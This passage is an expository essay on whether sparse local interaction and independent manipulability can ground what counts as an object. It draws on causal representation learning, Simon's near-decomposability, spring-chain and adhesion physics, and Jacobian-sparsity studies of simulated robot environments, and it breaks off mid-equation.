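# Sparse Local Interaction and Independent Manipulability as Grounds for Objecthood

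## What does it mean to call an object a module of a scene?

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers who build vision systems all ask what makes part of a scene a single object. If a hand reaches for a cup on a kitchen table, nobody counts the left half of the cup plus the tip of the thumb as an object. Some answers rely on appearance, defining an object as a patch of uniform colour, a region inside a closed outline, or an instance of a familiar category. Another answer relies on how objects affect one another. They push, support and block each other, but only occasionally and mostly when they touch, and a person can usually change one while the rest stay as they were. On this view, an object is a module, meaning a part of a causal system that one can change without altering how the other parts work.

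The idea of a module is older than its use for objects. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), a review of what causal inference offers machine learning, traces the idea to economics. In the 1940s Trygve Haavelmo assumed that one can change a single equation in a model of an economy without changing the others. Herbert Simon held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. He later studied systems whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. The review also contains the best-known short statement of the causal view of objects and most of the vocabulary needed to understand it.

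### Two blocks on a table

Suppose a red block and a blue block sit on a table under one lamp, and each casts a shadow. A variable is any quantity in the scene that can take different values, such as the position of the red block, the lamp, or the red block's shadow. A mechanism is the rule that determines a variable's value from its direct causes. For the shadow's position, that rule is geometric, and the direct causes are the positions of the block and the lamp.

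A structural causal model is a collection of such rules. Each variable Xᵢ has an assignment of the form

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

in which PAᵢ, the "parents", are the direct causes of Xᵢ and Uᵢ stands for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The sign := has a direction: the value on the left follows from those on the right and not the other way round. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives a graph, and this graph may not contain loops. The unexplained terms must also be statistically independent of each other. If they were not, the model would be missing some common cause.

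The ban on loops makes trouble as soon as the blocks collide, because the red block changes the motion of the blue one and the blue one changes the motion of the red one by an equal and opposite push. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that a structural causal model can still represent a collision if one "unrolls" it over time, though they find the result cumbersome and far from the way people talk about one ball launching another. Let R(t) and B(t) stand for the position and velocity of the two blocks at time t, H(t) for the push of a hand on the red block, L(t) for the position of the lamp and S(t) for that of the red block's shadow. Two of the rules are then

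R(t+1) := f(R(t), B(t), H(t), U(t))

S(t) := g(R(t), L(t))

and the blue block has rules of the same kind. Every arrow now runs from the present to the next moment, or from a block and the lamp to a shadow, and nothing runs in a circle.

An intervention is an outside change that sets a variable or replaces the rule that produces it. A hard intervention replaces the rule with a constant. If someone clamps the red block to one spot, for example, pushes and collisions no longer affect its position. A soft intervention changes the rule without fixing the variable's value. If someone waxes the underside of the block, it slides further for the same push. Schölkopf and colleagues also list uncertain interventions, in which a learner does not know which variable or mechanism the change affected, as is usually the case when it watches a table through a camera.

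Interventions distinguish causing from predicting. A displaced shadow is strong evidence that the block has moved, but washing out the shadow with a second lamp does not move the block. The 2021 review uses the standard example that open umbrellas suggest rain, but closing them does not stop it.

Modularity concerns the rules, not the values. When the hand shoves the red block into the blue one, the blue block moves, but modularity holds because the blue block still responds to a push exactly as it did before. Modularity would fail if clamping the red block somehow made the blue one heavier. A structural causal model attaches one mechanism to one variable, whereas a block has a position, a tilt, a speed, a colour and a weight. Calling the block a module therefore means that one can interfere with this bundle of variables and their rules without changing the rules for everything else.

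### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Researchers who expect the rules of a scene to separate neatly into modules usually assume the independent causal mechanisms principle. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that meet two distinct conditions: they do not influence one another, and they carry no information about one another.

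The half about influence is that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, waxing the red block does not change the blue block's friction. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, infer that one can in principle set a mechanism to a constant without affecting any other module, and that when one mechanism shifts, the rest tend to stay the same. They also tried to recover separate mechanisms from data. They altered images of handwritten digits in ten ways (eight small translations, contrast inversion and added noise), shuffled the results together without labels, and had ten neural networks compete to undo the changes, training on each image only the network that did best on it. The networks came to specialise, and they also worked on characters from other alphabets that were not in the training data. The modules here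 are image transformations, so the experiment supports the idea of separable mechanisms but has no direct bearing on objects.

The half about information is that you learn nothing about one mechanism from knowing another. Ordinary statistics has no good way to express this for deterministic rules, which are not random quantities, so Schölkopf and colleagues use compression. If each mechanism is written as a string of bits, two mechanisms are independent when compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) uses the Beuchet chair to show what happens when this kind of independence fails. The chair consists of two separate pieces that line up as a single chair from one vantage point. The arrangement of things in a room ordinarily gives no information about where the viewer stands, but this one does because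 someone built the pieces for that viewpoint. A viewer standing there sees the two pieces as one object.

The information half is harder to apply to everyday things than the influence half. Two blocks sawn from the same plank violate it if we take it literally, because once we measure how one slides, we know nearly everything about how the other will. Lange and Kording stress that people rely on this sort of resemblance all the time, as when they apply what they know about cups to bowls. We can rescue the principle by asking what we learn from a mechanism beyond what we already know about wood and gravity. But the influence half is the one that matters for objecthood, and the blocks satisfy it, because we can wax one without waxing the other.

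Schölkopf and colleagues move from the influence half of the principle to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a data distribution should usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. The principle rules out a change in one mechanism causing changes in others, but it allows many mechanisms to change at once by coincidence. The hypothesis adds the claim that this seldom happens.

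Whether a change looks sparse depends on how one describes the scene. Leaving time aside, suppose the positions of the red block and the lamp vary independently across many photographs. The joint distribution of block, lamp and shadow then splits into causal factors as P(R) · P(L) · P(S | R, L). An equally valid factorization, P(S) · P(R | S) · P(L | R, S), starts from the shadow. If someone moves the lamp's usual place to the other end of the table, only P(L) changes in the causal version. In the other version, P(S) changes because shadows fall elsewhere, and P(R | S) changes because a shadow in a given spot now indicates a different block position. The 2021 review gives a similar example. The spread of altitudes differs between Austrian and Swiss weather stations, but temperature should depend on altitude in nearly the same way in both countries, and only a factorization that runs from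 altitude to temperature keeps this shared dependence as a single factor.

The pixels a camera records are a bad description in this sense. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of fingers and a cube, in which one finger moves and the cube falls as a result. Only two causal variables change, the position of the finger and the position of the cube, and only the finger's position was set from outside. In the image, many pixels change, all along the path of the finger and the cube. Moving the camera or the lamp might have changed every pixel with a single intervention. The drawing was made to explain a hypothesis and is not a measurement, but it defines a research problem. The problem is to find, from the pixels alone, the variables in which the change was small.

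### Objects as parts that permit separate interventions

The review proposes objects as candidates for those variables, describing them as "constituents of scenes that in principle permit separate interventions." Schölkopf had made the point more bluntly two years earlier: "We can pick up one object, but not half an object." He was trying to explain why programs that learn to play Atari games by trial and error did better on a coarser version of the screen, even though a blurred screen would make the game harder for a person. He suggested that animals have ways of finding the moving figures in such a scene, by grouping pixels that move together (which Gestalt psychologists call "common fate") or that respond together to an intervention.

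Together, the two sentences rule out candidate objects that are too large or too small. The red and blue blocks are not one object, since a hand can move either and leave the other in place. The left half of the red block is not an object either, because lifting it also lifts the right half. Whether a thing made of detachable parts is one object or several depends on scale, and Schölkopf and colleagues allow both descriptions.

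The authors make their claim in a couple of sentences and two footnotes of a long review, without a proof or an experiment. They expect a good causal description of a scene to use objects as some of its building blocks, alongside lighting, viewing direction and orientation. Those can also change separately, but they aren't objects, so separate intervention isn't enough to identify an object. The intervention only has to be possible "in principle", so a boulder counts even if nobody is strong enough to move it.

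Later papers soon took up the claim. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) gives it as a reason for learning to represent objects separately, since objects can serve as independently manipulable causal variables. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark built around interventions, applies sparse mechanism shift at the level of whole objects. The natural strategy for this benchmark is to split a scene into its objects and attend to those whose state has changed.

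A footnote in the 2021 review uses forks and knives to argue against the obvious alternative, which is to identify objects by statistical independence. In photographs of dinner tables, a knife is much more likely to appear when there is a fork, so a system looking for statistically independent components would have every reason to merge the two into one object. We would normally want a representation to keep them separate. They appear together because of how people lay tables, and removing the fork neither moves the knife nor changes how either one behaves.

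The same distinction holds generally in causal models. Variables in a graph are often statistically dependent even when the mechanisms are independent, because effects carry information about their causes. Much early work on "disentangled" representations, which try to give each factor behind the data its own coordinate, looked for factors that vary independently. Schölkopf and colleagues identify this as the special case in which no variable has any parents, meaning that nothing in the scene acts on anything else. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) accordingly formulates independence between objects non-statistically, drawing on the independence of mechanisms.

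### The two tests

The causal view of objects contains two separate tests, which authors often conflate. The first is sparse local interaction, which means that at most moments each object's next state depends on few others, usually those it touches or nearly touches. This test concerns how the scene evolves when nobody interferes.

In the rule for the red block, B(t) appears among the causes of R(t+1) because the blocks can collide, but it makes no difference for almost all the positions the blocks might occupy. A local causal graph shows which variables influence which in the present state, rather than in any possible state. *SPARTAN* (2024), which describes a model for predicting how a scene will develop, builds the local graph by starting from the full one and deleting every arrow from one variable to another where, near the observed state, the second is independent of the first given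 its remaining parents. Two objects about to collide therefore have an arrow between them, but two objects far apart do not. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) divides the possible states into regions and gives each region its own subset of the full graph. In continuous time, an instantaneous collision occupies a region of zero size, which is too small to have its own graph, but in a model that advances in discrete steps, the states that lead to a collision within one step form a region of ordinary size.

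The second test is independent manipulability, which means that one can set an object's state from outside without directly setting any other object's state. The word "directly" allows for cases like the shove, in which a hand pushes the red block into the blue one. The hand acts only on the red block, and the blue block moves because the red one hits it.

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) gives a toy example in which sparse interaction and independent manipulability correspond to two different graphs. A person steers a robot by remote control on a field with a ball and a tree. The first graph has arrows between objects. The tree can stop the robot, the robot can kick the ball, the ball can bounce off the tree, and nothing moves the tree. The second graph has arrows from the controller to the objects, and its only arrow goes to the robot. The first graph is sparse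 because of how the objects affect each other, and the second because of how the remote control works. A device that jerked the robot and the ball at the same time would change the second graph without changing how robots, balls and trees behave. Nobody in this scene can act on the tree, so it counts as separately manipulable only in principle, since someone with the right tools could cut it down.

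Neither test depends on appearance. Grouping by colour separates the two blocks correctly only because they are different colours. If both were red and sat side by side, it would merge them into one patch, and a white stripe around one block would split that block into three pieces. Grouping by edges can mistake the shadows for objects, because their outlines are nearly as crisp as those of the blocks when the lamp is small and far away. Grouping by co-occurrence will join the blocks if every photograph in the collection shows them together.

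Working vision systems make errors of this kind. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) found that the Segment Anything Model, a widely used program for outlining regions of an image, often marks off logos on bottles, shadows and parts of a camera lens, which typically don't move separately when pushed. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems and reports that the program's successor still splits objects where the texture changes, while methods built on features that respond to category tend to fuse neighbouring things of the same kind. These observations come from sample images, but they are the kinds of errors the causal view would lead one to expect.

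Venkatesh and colleagues propose instead to define a segment as a group of pixels that move together under a variety of pokes, which is close to independent manipulability applied to images. They name these segments after Elizabeth Spelke, the developmental psychologist whose work on infants suggested the definition. In their example, a household robot clearing a dining table has to work out that a plate and the food on it will move together, while a napkin lying on the same plate is a separate object.

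## Are interactions between objects sparse and local?

The first test assumes that, at a given moment, few of the things on a table affect any particular one of them strongly enough to matter over the times we care about. The rest still affect it slightly, because all matter attracts all other matter by gravity and every lit surface throws a little light on the rest of the room. Herbert Simon worked out what such weak influences mean for systems in general.

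### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within groups of parts and weak, though not negligible, between groups. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely between cubicles. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

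We can describe the building by a matrix with one row and one column per cubicle. Each entry is the rate of heat flow between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon concludes that in any system of this shape, the group of parts in each block behaves almost as if the other groups were absent in the short run, and in the long run responds only to their aggregate state, such as the average temperature of a room. The mathematics comes from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which splits such a system into a set of independent subsystems and one slower system with a single variable for each subsystem.

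The quality of the approximation depends on more than ε. For systems that change at random, Courtois's (1975) *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* expresses the error in terms of both the strongest coupling between groups and properties of each group, including how close it is to splitting into smaller groups.

Masses and springs show the same thing in a form closer to solid objects. Suppose four balls of mass 1 sit in a line and can slide along it without friction. A spring of stiffness 100 joins the first ball to the second, and another joins the third to the fourth. A spring of stiffness 1 joins the second to the third. If x₁ to x₄ are the balls' displacements from rest, Newton's law gives

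x₁″ = −100(x₁ − x₂)

x₂″ = −100(x₂ − x₁) − (x₂ − x₃)

x₃″ = −(x₃ − x₂) − 100(x₃ − x₄)

x₄″ = −100(x₄ − x₃)

Any motion of the chain is a sum of simple motions in which all four balls oscillate at one frequency ω, so it is enough to find those. The chain is the same from either end, which leaves two cases. In the first, x₄ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂, so the weak spring never changes length, and ω² comes out as 0 or 200. In the second, x₄ = −x₁ and x₃ = −x₂, and ω² has to satisfy

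(ω²)² − 202ω² + 200 = 0

which has the roots 0.995 and 201.005. Taking square roots gives the four frequencies.

| Frequency ω | What the balls do |
|---|---|
| 0 | The whole chain drifts along the line |
| 1.00 | The two pairs move towards and away from each other |
| 14.14 | The balls in each pair vibrate against each other, and the weak spring keeps its length |
| 14.18 | The balls in each pair vibrate against each other, and the weak spring stretches and shortens |

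The chain has no vibration frequencies between 1 and 14. In the slow vibration, the two balls of a pair move in step to within 1%, so anyone watching the chain with a slow camera sees two things, each made of two balls. If we replace each pair with a single ball of mass 2, the slow frequency is exactly 1, which differs from the true value of 0.9975 by a quarter of 1%. If the stiff springs have stiffness 10 instead of 100, the error grows to 2.5%. If all three springs have stiffness 100, the frequencies are 0, 7.7, 14.1 and 18.5, with no wide gap between them. Even the slowest vibration then stretches the springs inside the pairs noticeably, and the middle of the chain is no more of a boundary than any other point.

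In both the spring system and Simon's building, the groups are independent only for a while, and the weaker the coupling, the longer this lasts. If someone sets the left pair vibrating while the right pair is still, about 2.5 per cent of the energy has crossed the weak spring after twenty vibrations, and nearly all of it has after two hundred. The transfer is complete because the two pairs have the same natural frequency and nothing damps them. Heat in Simon's building evens out instead.

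The chain with a weak spring divides into two things because of the contrast between strong and weak coupling. Locality can't explain the division, since each ball also acts only on its neighbours in the chain with three equal springs. Interactions in a glass of water are local too. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace 2024) describes a few centimetres of fluid as some 10²⁴ atoms or molecules, each interacting with its neighbours through fairly short-range forces. The forces within an atom operate at a very different energy scale from those between atoms, so physicists can often treat the atom as a single unit. No such difference in scale separates the left half of the water from the right. In the clearest derivations of fluid dynamics that Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the lowest-frequency patterns in the distribution of its particles, much as each pair of balls moves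 as a unit in the slow vibration of the chain.

### Strong bonds inside solids, weak ones between them

In a solid, chemical bonds act as the stiff springs. Simon ranks the forces in complex biochemical molecules by strength. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, take 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, hydrogen bonds take about 10, and van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between all atoms and molecules, take less. If we ignore every link weaker than a covalent bond, we are left with separate molecules. Smaller and more tightly bound units also vibrate faster. Simon adds that strong bonds often get used up. An oxygen atom can form two bonds, but when two oxygen atoms bond to each other, they use both, so only weaker forces act between the molecule and its neighbours.

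The surfaces of a cup and a table attract each other through van der Waals forces, which are strong at the atomic scale. *When are rough surfaces sticky?* (Pastewka and Robbins, 2013) points out that gecko feet use this attraction to produce a pull per unit area orders of magnitude greater than atmospheric pressure. If most surfaces stuck this strongly, a hand could never let go of a cup. Physicists call the fact that everyday objects rarely stick together despite these forces the adhesion paradox. *Two comments on adhesion* (2020) describes tests in which pairs of dry surfaces showed no macroscopic adhesion.

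Roughness largely explains why most solids don't stick together when they touch. *Theory of adhesion* (Persson and Scaraggi, 2014) explains that forces between uncharged surfaces fade within about a nanometre. The bumps on an ordinary surface are much taller than that, so two surfaces touch only at their highest points. Bringing more of their area within range requires squashing the bumps, which stores elastic energy. This energy is released when the surfaces separate, and it helps break any bonds that have formed. For most pairs of solids, it nearly cancels the energy gained by sticking. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give contamination as the other reason that materials in close contact do not join.

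Pastewka and Robbins simulated rough surfaces over a wide range of materials and found that surfaces do not stick when the energy gained per unit of contact area, divided by the stiffness of the solid, is below a threshold. Two clean pieces of diamond would gain about 10 joules per square metre on joining. Exposure to the environment typically reduces the attraction between surfaces to van der Waals forces, which provide about 0.05 joules per square metre, while the bonds inside the solid keep their full strength. At that level, only surfaces with slopes below roughly one part in a thousand will stick, such as atomically flat mica or the polished silicon used in chip-making. Tape and rubber stick because they are soft enough to follow the bumps, and a gecko's foot sticks because it divides into many fine rods that can bend separately. Pastewka and Robbins attribute the everyday experience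 that surfaces rarely stick to the fact that, in most materials, the forces holding a solid together are stronger than those making it adhere to something else. Near-decomposability requires this contrast, which holds for most things in a kitchen.

Unlike a weak spring joining two pairs of balls, the contact between two solids can disappear, change in stiffness, or couple them strongly. The table pushes up on the cup with a force equal to the cup's weight, and this force disappears when someone lifts the cup. Pastewka and Robbins note that, for surfaces that don't stick, the stiffness of a contact typically rises in proportion to the force pressing the surfaces together, so a block in a tightened vice is coupled much more firmly to the vice than a block resting on a table is to the table. Coupling is also strong in a collision. When one billiard ball hits another head-on, it can lose nearly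 all its speed in a fraction of a millisecond.

Near-decomposability and sparse local interaction are different assumptions, even though people often cite the first in support of the second. Near-decomposability requires the coupling between groups to be weak all the time, whereas sparse local interaction allows coupling of any strength, provided it is usually absent. The atoms in a cup and the atoms in a table satisfy near-decomposability reasonably well as long as nothing presses the cup and table hard together. Billiard balls satisfy sparse local interaction because they exert strong forces on each other, but only during brief collisions.

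The second assumption is less secure in crowded scenes. In a bowl of marbles, each marble constantly touches several others. At most twelve equal spheres can touch a given one, so the number of interacting pairs still grows in proportion to the number of marbles, not its square. But contacts pass forces along. When the cue ball hits a tightly racked triangle of billiard balls, the shock crosses the rack in well under a hundredth of a second, so over a hundredth of a second the last ball's motion depends on the first's. Interactions in a crowded scene are therefore sparse only over time steps short enough that each object responds just to those it touches, such as a millionth of a second for the billiard balls.

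Simon suspected that the orderliness of the world might partly be an illusion. People find nearly decomposable systems easy to understand, so we might fail to notice important systems of another kind. He left this question open, but he gave a reason to think that the structure is real. Suppose two watchmakers each build watches from a thousand parts, and any unfinished assembly falls to pieces when the maker is interrupted. One builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, while the other has to finish a whole watch without interruption. If there is a one per cent chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second takes about four thousand times as long. Simon concluded that complex things are mostly built from stable parts because other kinds would not have had time to form. This does not imply that the parts will be things a person would count as objects, and Simon applied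 the argument equally to cells, empires and the steps of a proof.

### Forces that act at a distance

Adhesion fades within a nanometre, but gravity, magnetism and light act over longer distances. These long-range interactions are the strongest support for the objection that everything affects everything else, and the answer to it differs for each one.

Gravity between ordinary objects is weak enough to ignore. Two one-kilogram blocks with their centres ten centimetres apart attract each other with less than seven billionths of a newton, under a billionth of their weight. On a frictionless table they would take about twenty minutes to move one centimetre closer together. On a real table friction holds them still, because a block slides only when the sideways force reaches a substantial fraction of its weight. Friction therefore keeps many weak influences from changing a block's position at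 all.

A strong influence that acts equally on two things doesn't separate them or change how they move relative to each other. The Earth's pull on the same blocks is strong, but it is almost the same everywhere in the room. Lifting a block by a metre reduces it by about one part in three million. The pull therefore appears in the rule for each block as a constant and does not make one block's motion depend on another's. The Sun pulls on the Moon about twice as hard as the Earth does, yet the Earth and the Moon form a pair. The Sun pulls on both almost equally, so they fall around it together, and the difference between its pulls on them is only about one per cent of the Earth's pull on the Moon.

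Some influences that are neither weak nor uniform still depend on only a few facts about their source. The Moon's pull on the sea depends almost entirely on its mass and position, and its craters make practically no difference. We would expect this from Simon's second conclusion, that distant groups respond only to one another's aggregates. But the tides would change if the Moon moved, so the causal graph still needs an arrow from the Moon to the sea, even though the influence depends on only a few numbers.

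Electrical forces would be far more disruptive than gravity if objects usually carried a net charge. Simon observes that they rarely do, because the positive and negative charges within atoms and molecules mostly cancel out. Persson and Scaraggi name charged bodies as an important exception to the rule that surface forces are short-ranged. The usual explanation of why a cup does not attract a napkin does not apply to a balloon rubbed on a jumper, which will attract scraps of paper across a gap.

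Two strong magnets break the premise. In the point-dipole approximation, two one-centimetre neodymium cubes lined up pole to pole five centimetres apart attract each other with a force of about a tenth of a newton, which is more than either weighs. Each one's motion depends on where the other is and which way it faces, even with only air between them. A few numbers are enough to describe each magnet, but the other magnet's motion still depends on those numbers at every moment. The problem is limited because the force falls off with the fourth power of distance. At ten centimetres it is sixteen times smaller, and at half a metre it is about one seven-thousandth of a magnet's weight. We can keep the first test by letting "nearly touches" cover a larger distance for magnets than for cups. Two magnets among twenty cups still leave a sparse graph, with one pair that interacts across a gap, but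 the test is of little use for a drawer full of loose magnets, where the graph is not sparse.

Light barely pushes objects; full sunlight on one side of a ten-centimetre block exerts a force of about thirty billionths of a newton. But it strongly affects how they look, so whether light makes a scene densely connected depends on whether the variables describe positions or appearances. Light can also move things indirectly, when something responds to it. If a person sees a cup at the edge of a table and catches it, the cup has influenced the person's arm from a metre away. Simon noticed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, which makes closeness in space a poorer guide to what interacts with what. A light switch and its lamp interact sparsely but not locally, and a scene with people or electronics contains many such pairs.

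### Local causal graphs

Even if we leave out every force that acts at a distance, the causal graph of a scene remains dense because of how its arrows are defined. A causal graph normally has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second in at least one possible situation. Any ball on a billiard table could hit any other, so every ball has an arrow to every other ball. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* that this makes the global graph nearly useless, since it is no sparser than a graph that treats the whole table as a single thing. They quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "there are (almost) no true zeros."

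Their solution is the local causal graph, which keeps only the arrows that matter in the present state. They define it for any region of the possible states by restricting each object's rule to that region and deleting every arrow that the restricted rule no longer depends on. For a robot with two arms, the global graph connects the arms because they can touch. In the region where they are far apart, the local graph splits into two separate pieces.

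The definition also removes the Earth's gravity. Pitis and colleagues note that a variable that is constant throughout the region loses its arrows, because a function's output cannot vary with an input that never changes. The Earth's mass is such a variable, since it is the same in every state a kitchen can be in. The pull between two magnets varies from state to state and keeps its arrows.

Pitis and colleagues used the sparsity and locality of interactions to generate training data. Suppose a program has recorded two moments of a game, and in both the red ball is far from the blue one. It can combine the red ball's motion from the first recording with the blue ball's from the second to create a moment that never happened but could have. The balls must also be far apart in the combined version, so the method rejects combinations in which they are not. With n recordings of m independent groups,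 there are up to nᵐ combinations. The balls must also obey the same rules in both recordings. The paper illustrates this with two rooms, one with an icy floor. In either room alone, the state of the floor is independent of how things move, but mixing recordings from the two would combine icy ground with motion from dry ground.

They tested the method on agents that learn by trial and error. In a version of Pong with two paddles and a ball, agents trained on 25,000 recorded moments scored 13.2. Adding an equal amount of recombined data raised the score to 43.8. With 250,000 recorded moments the gain was smaller, from 78.2 to at most 87.8. In another test, a robot arm had to slide two pucks onto targets. Here the researchers replaced the learned graph with the assumption that objects more than ten centimetres apart do not interact, and the agent learned in roughly half the time. The same crude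 rule worked for a second task with different dynamics.

If separated balls affected each other, the recombined moments would teach the agents false physics, so these results offer some support for local interaction. That support is limited because the experiments took place in simulators whose programmers had left out most long-range forces. The method also needs someone to divide the state into objects beforehand. It uses the sparse interaction between those objects, and leaves open whether sparse interaction could be used to identify objects. In a task with four moving shapes, agents given the true local graph always did better than agents that had to learn it.

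### Measuring who influences whom

Where the derivatives exist, Pitis and colleagues define the true local graph by the nonzero entries of the Jacobian. If s is the list of present state variables and s′ is the list of next ones, the Jacobian's entry in row j and column i is ∂s′ⱼ/∂sᵢ, the rate at which the jth next value changes with the ith present one. A nonzero entry means that, in the present state, variable i influences the next value of variable j.

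For example, two pucks of equal mass on frictionless ice each move at a constant velocity while they are apart. When they collide head-on without losing energy, they exchange velocities.

| | Red's velocity now | Blue's velocity now |
|---|---|---|
| Red's next velocity, pucks apart | 1 | 0 |
| Blue's next velocity, pucks apart | 0 | 1 |
| Red's next velocity, pucks colliding | 0 | 1 |
| Blue's next velocity, pucks colliding | 1 | 0 |

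While the pucks are apart, each depends only on itself, but when they collide they are coupled about as strongly as possible, because each then depends entirely on the other.

A zero in the Jacobian covers only very small changes, so larger ones may still have an effect. If the pucks are about to pass each other with a millimetre to spare, nudging one by a hundredth of a millimetre doesn't affect the other, but nudging it two millimetres towards the other causes a collision. Only an entry that is zero in every possible state guarantees no arrow in the global graph.

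Counting exact zeros ignores the size of the entries, which also matters. For the two one-kilogram blocks above, gravity gives an entry of about 10⁻⁹ in metres and seconds, over a step of a hundredth of a second, which is far too small to notice but not zero. If every nonzero entry counts as an interaction, everything in the real world interacts with everything else, and a simulator produces exact zeros only because its designers left such forces out. The length of the step also affects the count. In the chain of four balls, the acceleration of the first does not depend on the position of the fourth, but over any finite time the fourth has some influence on the first, and every entry becomes nonzero.

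### Eight simulated environments

In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to environments commonly used to train simulated robots. Much recent work on world models (learned models that predict an environment's next state) assumes that each variable depends on few others. Pandaram and colleagues suspected that researchers had mainly checked this assumption in environments built to satisfy it.

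They chose eight tasks from a standard collection and trained an agent to do each one well. They then recorded a million steps per task, adding some noise to the agents' actions for variety. The simulator can calculate exact derivatives, so they obtained the true Jacobian at every step. They counted an entry as zero if its absolute value was below 10⁻¹², then checked which entries stayed at zero throughout the sample.

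| Environment | What moves | State variables | State entries always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallInCup | A cup and a ball on a string | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| CartpoleBalance | A pole hinged to a cart | 4 | 0 of 16 |
| CheetahRun | A jointed running body | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| ReacherHard | A two-part arm | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |
| FingerSpin | A jointed finger and a hinged object | 6 | 0 of 36 |
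| FingerTurnEasy | A jointed finger and a hinged object | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| WalkerRun | A jointed walking body | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | A chain of swimming segments | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) |

Half the environments had no entries that were always zero, and the rest had few. In every environment, each entry linking an action to a next state was nonzero at least once. The global graph could be even less sparse than this suggests, since an entry that was zero for a million steps might be nonzero in a state the agent never reached. Pandaram and colleagues conclude that global sparsity is rare in these environments and that researchers shouldn't assume it in learned models.

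The few permanent zeros probably have little to do with separate parts. The cheetah and walker environments each have 18 variables and 17 zeros, which is the number we would get if one variable affected only itself. A body's position along an endless flat floor is such a variable, because running works the same way wherever the body starts. The arm has 4 variables and 3 zeros, and its overall angle could play the same role. The swimmer can move in two directions across a plane, which would account for its 30 zeros, 15 for each direction. For the cart and pole, the same reasoning predicts three zeros but there are none, perhaps because the cart runs on a rail that has ends. If this explanation is right, the percentages in the table reflect the symmetry of the space in which the bodies move, not the number of objects.

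The study is also an imperfect test of claims about objects because five of its eight environments contain a single jointed body, possibly with a floor that does not move and so is not part of the state. Pushing a running body's thigh also accelerates its shin, trunk and other leg, because the joints transmit the force. Someone who thinks that objects are modules would expect the variables of one body to depend heavily on each other. The causal view therefore predicts dense Jacobians in these five environments, and they would count against it only if the parts of a jointed body were supposed to be separate objects.

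In the remaining three environments, two things can touch and separate. One has the ball and its cup, and the other two each have a finger and a hinged object. None of the three has permanent zeros. We would expect this from Pitis and colleagues' argument about billiard balls, since a finger that can ever touch an object must have an arrow to it in the global graph. The relevant evidence is how the entries change over time.

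Here the results favour the first test. Few entries in the Jacobian are zero when the finger is pushing the object, and many more are zero when the object spins freely. For the ball and cup, there are many zeros while the string is slack and few when it is taut or the ball is sitting in the cup. Pandaram and colleagues also found that the share of zeros took only a handful of values in each environment, presumably one for each combination of contacts, and that individual entries mostly stayed zero or nonzero for several steps before switching. The running bodies showed a similar pattern as their feet met and left the ground. The arm, which touches nothing, never switched.

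The share of zeros in the whole matrix is a crude measure of separation between objects, because it counts entries within one object as well as entries between two. A test of objecthood would use only the entries between objects. In the finger environments, the state is an angle and a speed for each of two finger joints and one hinge, so 16 of the 36 state-to-state entries link the finger to the object. If the two interact only through contact, those 16 should all be zero whenever they are apart, however dense the other 20 are. For the ball and cup, 32 of the 64 entries link the two objects.

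It would also need a different sample of moments. The agents in this study were good at tasks that reward contact. An agent that has caught the ball, for example, keeps it in the cup, so the ball and cup interact constantly. Recordings from such agents contain more contact than a scene where objects mostly lie on a table, so they probably understate how sparse interaction usually is. Pandaram and colleagues chose these recordings because they capture the states that are most important for a useful model to predict, and they acknowledge that more varied data would be a better check.

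They also asked whether an ordinary neural network learns this pattern by itself. They trained networks with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state and calculated the networks' Jacobians, this time counting anything below 10⁻⁶ as zero. Training raised the share of zeros, but the share remained orders of magnitude below the true value. Penalising nonzero entries in general produced more zeros but worsened the predictions. Showing the networks the true Jacobians during training also produced more zeros, though still fewer than in the simulator, and did not significantly change their accuracy in predicting the next state. A network can evidently make fairly good predictions one step ahead without capturing which things influence which.

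## What does it take to change one object and leave the others alone?

The second test, independent manipulability, is roughly whether a person can move the red block and leave the blue one alone. This wording is too loose to settle some cases. A shove may send the red block into the blue one half a second later. A shadow moves whenever its block does. Nobody can lift the bottom block of a stack without moving the rest.

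To state the test exactly, divide the scene's variables into groups x₁ to xₙ, one for each candidate object. Let fᵢ be the rule that gives the next state of group i from the present state of all the groups. Write x for the state the scene would have had without the intervention and x̃ for the state it has with it. Group i is independently manipulable if some available intervention at some time t gives

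x̃ᵢ(t) ≠ xᵢ(t)

x̃ⱼ(t) = xⱼ(t) for every other group j

and leaves the rules f₁ to fₙ as they were. A division of the scene into objects passes the test if every group in it does.

### States, rules and later effects

The requirement about rules separates moving a thing from altering how it behaves. A block sliding on a film of oil obeys

m x″ = −c x′

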